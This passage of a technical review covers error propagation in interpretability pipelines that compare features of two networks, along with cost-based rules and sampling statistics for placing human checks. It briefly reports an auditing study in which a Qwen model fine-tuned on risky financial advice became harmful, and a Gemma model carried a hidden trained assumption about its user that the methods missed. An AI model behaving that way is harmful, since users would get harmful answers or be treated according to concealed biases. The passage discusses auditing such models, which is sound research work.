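*PCFBench* (Chen, Shu and Ren, 2026) tests a pipeline that designs optical fibres. Four agents in turn identify the type of fibre from an image, estimate how much light it loses, diagnose the cause and propose a change. With GPT-4o-mini, end-to-end success was 0.380 when each agent received the correct answers for the earlier stages and 0.215 when it received the earlier agents' predictions. With Qwen-VL-Max, the figures were 0.440 and 0.295. Upstream errors lowered success with both models, but more than half of the cases failed even when the upstream answers were correct.

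The end-to-end figures are hard to interpret exactly. A success requires both the right type of fibre and the right direction of change. For GPT-4o-mini's run on predictions, the published rates imply that the direction was right in about 44% of cases, regardless of whether the type was right. When the pipeline receives the right type, success should depend only on the direction, but the success rate was 38%. Either the correct context made the direction worse or the two runs were scored differently. The accuracy of choosing which property of the fibre to change is a safer illustration. It was 0.485 when the pipeline received the right answers and 0.325 when it received predictions.

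*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which upstream errors mattered much less. The pipeline sorts the criticisms in peer reviews by topic, then judges who was right when a paper's authors disputed one. People checked the results for 50 papers. Weighted by length, the judgments were wrong 31% of the time when the sorting was right and 47% when it was faulty. But 89% of the text had been sorted correctly, so only 16% of the wrong judgments, by length, followed faulty sorting.

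If correcting the faulty items made them as easy as the others, the total error rate would fall only from 33.2% to 31.4%. This is an estimate, because Deng and colleagues compared inputs that were already clean or faulty instead of replacing the faulty ones with correct answers. The true gain could be smaller, since some papers may be hard for both stages. The judgments were entirely right for 48% of papers and entirely wrong for 18%, which suggests that difficulty varies a lot between papers.

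A feature comparison could be more like the fibre pipeline. Upstream errors are much more common when a dictionary misses 40% of the shared concepts than when a sorting stage mishandles 11% of the text.

### Inserting a known error

Nobody knows the right answers for a real pair of networks, but researchers can insert an error and follow it through the later stages. Bu and colleagues did this with their pipeline of four agents and measured the ratio of accuracy with the fault to accuracy without it. They used the same arrangement of agents both times so that they wouldn't mistake a general benefit of seeing the original problem for recovery from the fault. Showing the original problem to later agents raised the ratio by 0.39, and the whole gain came from the agent that received the faulty message directly.

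A researcher could delete some well-matched features from B's dictionary and rerun the later stages. The deleted features represent shared concepts, so if the pipeline now reports one of these concepts as exclusive to A, the report is false. The share of these false exclusives that the causal test removes estimates how well the test catches errors caused by missing features. The experiment doesn't measure how often real dictionaries miss features, and well-matched features may be easier to test than the ones dictionaries usually miss.

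### Staged diagnosis with DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a tool that helps an expert diagnose features one fault at a time. They tried it on all 16,384 features of a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the expert sees snippets from 20 examples with weak and strong activations, along with labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each label has a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score. The embedding score compares a vector for the label with vectors for the snippets and needs no language model as scorer.

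The tool also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits their labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and computes

$$C = \frac13 \sum_k \frac{|E_k| - 1}{2} \sum_{j \in k} w_j$$

Here $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$, and $w_j$ is one divided by the number of phrases in the label containing phrase $j$. $C$ measures agreement, which is only a proxy for accuracy. It is 1 if all three labels fully agree, and one third if two agree and the other is unrelated.

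The diagnosis has three steps:

1. The expert compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions. If two features divide a concept arbitrarily, they are a case of incoherent splitting, which is a fault of the dictionary.
2. For each remaining feature, the expert looks for a pattern in the snippets and checks whether the labels describe it. If they do, the feature is well explained.
3. For the rest, the expert decides what went wrong. The labels may have missed a surface pattern such as a shared word fragment (missed syntax) or a shared topic or tone (missed context). If the snippets have no common pattern, the fault is in the dictionary (noisy activation).

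The order matters because a label can be accurate even when the dictionary is faulty. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which another feature covered. Each label fitted its own feature, so better labels wouldn't have helped. An expert noticed the arbitrary exception only by reading the two side by side.

### What the experts found

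Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool and made 138 to 168 judgments. They assigned only 85 to 106 features each to a final category by hand. A classifier trained on these judgments sorted the others, with these totals:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
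| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In all three sets of results, most failures are attributed to the dictionary. Judging by hand, each expert also found more noisy features (16 to 25) than features whose labels missed something (5 to 9). But the tool chose many of those features because they were typical or ambiguous, so they aren't a random sample. The noisy category may also be too broad. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or features best explained by their effect on the output, may need their own category.

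To check the diagnoses, Kim and colleagues used the reference set of 233 features mentioned earlier, which contains every feature that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a category and gave reasons, and one author made the final decision without seeing the experts' answers. They then compared the experts with automatic thresholds on decoder similarity and label scores. These are the shares of each category that were correctly recognised:

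| | Automatic thresholds | Single experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The thresholds classified most of the noisy features as well explained, so anyone who used them to clean a dictionary before matching would keep most of the noise. This difference does not show up in the overall scores. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the five categories with equal weight, was 0.36 for the thresholds and 0.37 to 0.41 for single experts.

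The experts' low scores came mostly from the classifier. Their hand judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's categories scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier's scores may understate its accuracy on ordinary features, because the reference set contains many ambiguous ones. But rare categories are a problem for the classifier. For example, it had to learn the missed-context category from only the two or three cases that each expert found by hand.

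Combining two experts raised macro-F1 to between 0.50 and 0.54, and combining all three raised it to 0.62. Every feature in the reference set had a hand judgment from at least one expert, so pooling all three replaced every classifier guess with a hand judgment. These replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct answers, summed over the three sessions, compared with 9 from majority voting. The score of 0.62 therefore doesn't apply to the thousands of features that nobody examined.

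The ranking may also depend on the author's standards. The experts agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 to 0.66) and differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones.

Seeing the labels too early may also have affected the experts. One read the explainers' shared phrases before the snippets. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert searched for that idea, found few examples and rejected the label. The expert later noticed variants such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other judgments in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information one sees. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses first and showed no such pattern. Three people are too few to establish the cause, but hiding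 the labels until the expert has read the snippets is easy.

One expert also wanted to enter new text to see whether a feature would activate. The tool can't do this, so it can't show how much relevant text a feature misses.

Puri and colleagues offer an automatic way to separate some of these faults. Besides purity and faithfulness, they score how clear the label is and how strongly the feature responds to the labelled concept. A clear label with low purity suggests a different problem than an unclear label does. They found that relying on a single measure often gave incomplete or misleading labels. The combined scores can guide a diagnosis, but one fault can lower several of them at once, a weakness they share with DECODE's thresholds.

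### When the reference label is wrong

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* analyzed 100 zero scores for descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B features. Poor reference labels from Neuronpedia caused 43.5% of them, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, caused 11%. Another 18% involved rarely active features. The remaining 27% or so were plain errors by the describing model.

Some of the poor reference labels were ambiguous and others were wrong. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label was about computational processes. The model correctly described the feature as responding to comparisons and contrasts, and the judge gave this description a score of 0 because it didn't match the label.

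The researchers also count failures on rare features as errors by the describing model, though understandable ones. With those included, the model caused about 45% of the low scores, roughly as many as the reference labels did. The researchers were judging their own system, and every fault they found in a reference label improved its apparent performance. However, independent evidence also favors the model. When another model used the descriptions to predict activations, those from the best version of the describing model achieved an average correlation of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for the reference labels.

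These percentages apply only to descriptions with the lowest score, so they don't measure what share of all Neuronpedia labels are poor or how often the judge is wrong in general. They also leave out errors that raise a score. The model learned from labels of the same kind, so it may have learned their typical mistakes, and the judge would count a description as a success if it made the same mistake as the label. Finding such cases would require examining a sample of high-scoring descriptions.

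### Why matching is still missing

Both studies found that a low score often reflects a fault in a different part of the pipeline from the one being scored. Kim and colleagues' experts blamed the dictionary, while the researchers in the error analysis often blamed the reference labels. The studies seem to disagree about which part is usually at fault, but they used different categories, and the choice of categories can change which stage is blamed. The error analysis had no category for features without a pattern. Any label for such a feature would fit only some of its snippets, so the researchers would probably have counted the label as poor.

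Neither study covers matching, because each examines the features of one network at a time. An expert can recognise a noisy feature by reading its snippets, but recognising a missed match requires searching another dictionary. Researchers also can't use oracle substitution on real networks, because they know the true pairs only in synthetic data. Minder and colleagues came closest. When they changed the crosscoder's sparsity method, the false exclusives, poor labels and failed causal test largely disappeared together. This traced the problem to extraction, but a crosscoder has no separate matching stage to test.

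The same staged approach could work for a reported difference. Suppose a pipeline reports that only network A represents apologies. An expert could check the following points in order and stop at the first fault:

| Check | Result that reveals a fault | Stage at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Do the snippets that activate A's feature share a pattern? | No | Extraction in A |
| Does the label describe that pattern? | No | Labelling |
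| Does B's dictionary contain a feature for the same pattern? | Yes | Matching |
| Can a classifier detect the pattern in B's activations without using the dictionary? | Yes | Extraction in B |

The last check is the hardest to interpret. The classifier may succeed only because B's activations preserve information about individual words, so the researcher should repeat the check on a copy of B with random weights. If the classifier does equally well there, its success on B is weak evidence that B represents apologies. If it fails on B, the networks may really differ, or the classifier may have been too simple to find the concept.

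## Where to place human checks and causal tests

An expert who spent three minutes on each of network A's 10,000 features would need 500 hours. Most teams don't have that much time, so they have to choose which outputs to check and trust the rest.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the harm it should prevent, on average, exceeds its cost:

$$p\,d\,(1-r)\,m\,V > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $d$ the probability that the check would detect the error, and $r$ the probability that a later stage would catch it anyway. The variable $m$ is the average number of claims in the final report that depend on the output, $V$ is the value of keeping one false claim out of the report, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

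Factories use a simpler version, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming derived for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory should test every part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of a test divided by the cost of a later repair, and none otherwise. In one of Deming's examples, testing a circuit cost 30 cents and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars, so testing paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual share was 0.015%, so the company was wasting money by testing every circuit.

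Deming's rule is all-or-nothing because it assumes that every part has the same chance of being bad. The outputs of a feature pipeline differ in how likely they are to be wrong, so a team should start with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute. The rule also covers checks between the steps of a process, but Papadakis notes that it assumes a stable process. A team that changes its explainer or moves to a new pair of networks therefore needs to measure its error rates again.

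### Spending 40 hours on the 10,000-feature example

In the version of the example where B's dictionary has only 60% of the shared concepts, the pipeline reports 797 differences. Of these, 437 are false, 72 are real but mislabelled, and 288 are right. Suppose the team has 40 hours of an expert's time. Checking a label takes one minute, roughly the pace of the experts who used DECODE. A full check, which includes searching B's activations for the concept without using B's dictionary, takes three minutes. The expert finds 80% of errors, corrects wrong labels and never rejects a correct claim. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

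| How the team spends its budget | Errors removed or corrected in the report | Precision of the report |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 36% |
| Label checks on 2,400 random features of A | 14 | 38% |
| Full checks on 800 random flagged features, before the causal test | 68 | 40% |
| A second dictionary for B, which raises coverage from 60% to 75% | 128 | 43% |
| Full checks on all 797 final claims | 407 | 77% |

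These differences follow from the rule. Only 360 of A's 10,000 features become real differences in the report, so $m$ is 0.036 for a random label, and each label check fixes $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.036 \approx 0.006$ errors on average. For a false candidate before the causal test, $r$ is 0.9, because the test would have rejected nine in ten of them. No later step removes errors from the final claims, so $r$ is 0 and each check there fixes about half an error on average.

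Even label checks are more effective at the end of the pipeline. Checking only the labels of the 797 reported features would take 13 hours and correct 58 of them, four times as many as 40 hours of checking random features would correct.

The second dictionary mostly requires computing time, so the team might be able to do both. The report would then shrink to 669 claims, which the expert could check in 33 hours, and precision would rise to 82%.

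Checking final claims can't recover the 50 exclusive features that matching paired with a wrong partner, or the 90 that the causal test rejected. This check was also feasible only because the causal test had already removed 3,933 false candidates without using any of the expert's time.

### What a spot check can show

To use the rule, a team needs estimates of the pipeline's error rates, which usually come from spot checks. If $k$ of $n$ randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is $\hat p = k/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 18 errors in 60 checks, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 42%.

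Checking a targeted sample, such as the 60 pairs closest to the match threshold, usually finds more errors per hour. But it can't give the overall error rate, because it leaves out the ordinary pairs. Suppose matching reports 1,000 borderline pairs and 4,000 clear ones, and an expert checks 60 random pairs from each group, finding 24 errors among the borderline pairs and 3 among the clear ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 22.5%. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size gives the right estimate, $(1{,}000 \times 0.40 + 4{,}000 \times 0.05)/5{,}000 = 12\%$.

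This correction works only if every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used the correction to measure how well short descriptions fit neurons in image models. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images may not include the one described. Their sampling therefore favoured images that activated the neuron and seemed to contain the concept, and their estimate gave those images less weight. This took about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for similar accuracy. With 90 images and two raters for each, checking one description cost 72 cents.

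Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which causes trouble when few matches are wrong. If 20 of 1,000 matches are wrong and a reviewer misjudges 13% of all matches, the reviewer would reject about 17 wrong matches and 127 right ones. Experts probably make fewer mistakes than paid online raters, but a second person should still check the rejected matches.

A random check that finds no errors also has a simple interpretation, called the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%:

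$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 60 checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 checks with no errors. Even a 5% error rate can be too high for a comparison. If a pipeline wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,500 shared concepts as different, it would report 475 false differences, more than the 450 true ones it flags.

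The bound also depends on how well the reviewer detects errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no harm. If the reviewer notices only 80% of errors, the bound after 60 clean checks rises to about 6%.

An average over the plausible error rates, weighted by what the team already knew, is a better choice of $p$ than the upper bound when deciding what to check. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire, and here it could send the expert to a stage that has few errors. Prior knowledge matters because supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different results. After 60 checks that find no errors, two common ones give averages of 1.6% and 0.8%.

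Adding up the bounds for several stages is also too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out for combined probabilities generally. If four stages each pass 60 random checks, their 5% bounds add up to 20%. But the probability that all four samples are clean is about $e^{-60(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4)}$, so the 95% bound on the sum of the four error rates is only 5%.

### What each kind of check is good for

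People can judge whether a set of snippets has something in common without being given a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this on 56 features of a small language model. A person saw five snippets, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the feature's strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the features similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so a language model could do a first pass and leave the doubtful features to people. The human judges were the researchers, and other people might do worse.

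The same test could be adapted to check matches, although no published study seems to have tried this with people. The reviewer would see four snippets for A's feature and one for B's. If the features represent the same concept, the reviewer should pick out B's snippet about 20% of the time. Eight or more correct answers in 20 rounds would happen by chance only 3% of the time, so a score that high would suggest a false match.

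The ordinary test has to come first, because a reviewer will also fail to find the odd snippet if neither feature has a pattern. The snippets also need similar activation strengths. When Paulo and Belrose mixed one weakly activating snippet with four strong ones for the same feature, a Llama model picked out the weak one 51% of the time.

People checking a label should see weak activations as well as the strongest ones, and snippets that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that checking a label against the strongest activations alone measures only recall, so a label that is too broad can pass.

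Language models can test labels cheaply. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an agent that tries each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, then revises the label up to four times. This cost 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.02 cents for a single attempt, and they estimate it would cost less than 13 cents with a frontier model. At 13 cents each, testing all 797 final labels would cost about $100.

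It's less clear that the revisions help. A revised label ranked above the first attempt for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model, but the first attempt was compared with up to four revisions. If there were four revisions and all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank above the first attempt 80% of the time by chance.

Causal tests are the right check for claims about effects, and the earlier table of claims and tests shows which experiment each claim needs. Repeated training runs show whether a feature would reappear in a retrained dictionary, and a null distribution shows whether a correlation is higher than chance. Both methods take computing time but very little of an expert's time. Neither human review nor causal tests can replace them.

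### Check early, check late or remove stages

The budget example favours late checks, but manufacturing advice often favours early ones. *When to Inspect!* (Tang and Tang, 1996) recommends inspecting after steps that often produce faults, before expensive steps, and before steps that hide faults. Labelling and one-to-one matching can hide a fault by giving a noisy feature a fluent label or a partner.

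The argument for late checks is that the pipeline discards most features before they can affect its conclusions. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched for features specific to language families, their automated screening kept only 0.2% to 4.0% of the candidates, so time spent perfecting the others would have been wasted.

I think where to place a check depends on whether it tests a single output or a setting. A label or pair usually affects at most one claim, so checking it can wait, but a match threshold affects thousands of pairs. In the earlier example, a loose threshold lowered the precision of the matches from 92% to 70%. A random check of 60 pairs would take three hours and find about 18 wrong ones, compared with about 5 at 92% precision. Tightening the threshold would then raise the number of truly exclusive features on the flagged list from 250 to 450, which no check of the final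 claims could do.

A third option is to remove stages, along with the errors they could introduce. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) compared two ways to find differences between models from their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the pipeline grouped and summarised these descriptions. The other method ran the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers.

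On 500 new prompts, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The simple method's findings described broader patterns of behaviour, while the SAE method's often described particular words or symbols. Both methods found that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had become harmful, but only the simple method found that its answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

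Neither method revealed that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was female. The assumption rarely showed in the answers, and Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed it. They used their SAE only on the text of the answers, so the study doesn't test crosscoders or other methods that compare the networks' own activations.

For a question about behaviour, a team should therefore try the simple method first and add features only if they reveal something it misses. The simple method can't establish which concepts two networks share internally. It also still needs human checks, and Kempf and colleagues consider manual verification of important findings essential.

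### BehaviorBox as a working example

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection of text, it combines a vector for the word in its context with the probability each model gave that word. It trains an SAE with 3,000 features on the results. The same SAE covers both models, so the pipeline has no stage for matching features between them. The features describe text and predictions rather than concepts inside the networks.

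The pipeline leaves the manual work until the end:

1. An automatic filter keeps a feature only if the models' probabilities for its most strongly activating words differ enough. The median difference must exceed 0.1, or the median ratio must exceed about 2.7.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads up to 20 of these words in context, decides whether they form a coherent group and writes a label.
3. In a second pass, the same model sees the label beside the examples and keeps it, replaces it or rejects the feature.
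4. Tjuatja and Neubig rewrite inaccurate labels by hand. They discard a feature if its examples have no common pattern or if the label fits fewer than ten of them.

In four comparisons of models that differed in size or training, only 9 to 26 features reached the final list, so a person could check every label. A second pass by a model is a weaker safeguard than this human check, because the model may miss the same pattern twice.

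Correcting a label can also change the finding. After the manual check, Tjuatja and Neubig removed the words that didn't fit each label and recalculated the differences. In the comparison of Llama 2 7B with 13B, 5 of the 13 listed features then fell below both original cutoffs. For one feature, about descriptions of landscapes, the median difference in probability was only 0.003. A separate problem in the OLMo 2 list is that four of the five features on which the 7B model did better have nearly the same label and identical scores, so they are probably one finding counted four times.

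Tjuatja and Neubig also tested eight predictions about two of the models, such as which one would use more tabs, on new text those models wrote. Six held. They chose features that referred to specific words because those were easy to count, so we can't infer that three quarters of all the findings would hold.

### A checklist

This order puts settings first, automated tests next and most of the expert's time last.

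| Step | Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the models' answers using only a language model | Feature stages that add errors but no new findings |
| 2 | Compare a network with itself, using dictionaries trained from different seeds | False exclusives caused by unstable or missing features |
| 3 | Repeat the matching with shuffled documents | Matches that occur by chance |
| 4 | Have a person judge 60 random matched pairs | A match threshold that is too loose |
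| 5 | Search B's activations for each flagged concept without using B's dictionary | Shared concepts that B's dictionary lacks |
| 6 | Run causal tests on the remaining candidates, with fresh prompts and random directions as controls | False claims about effects |
| 7 | Test the surviving labels on weak activations and near misses | Labels that are false, too broad or too narrow |
| 8 | Rerun the filters after correcting a label | Findings that depended on the wrong label |
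| 9 | Have a person check every final claim, or a random sample if there are too many | Errors that every earlier step missed |
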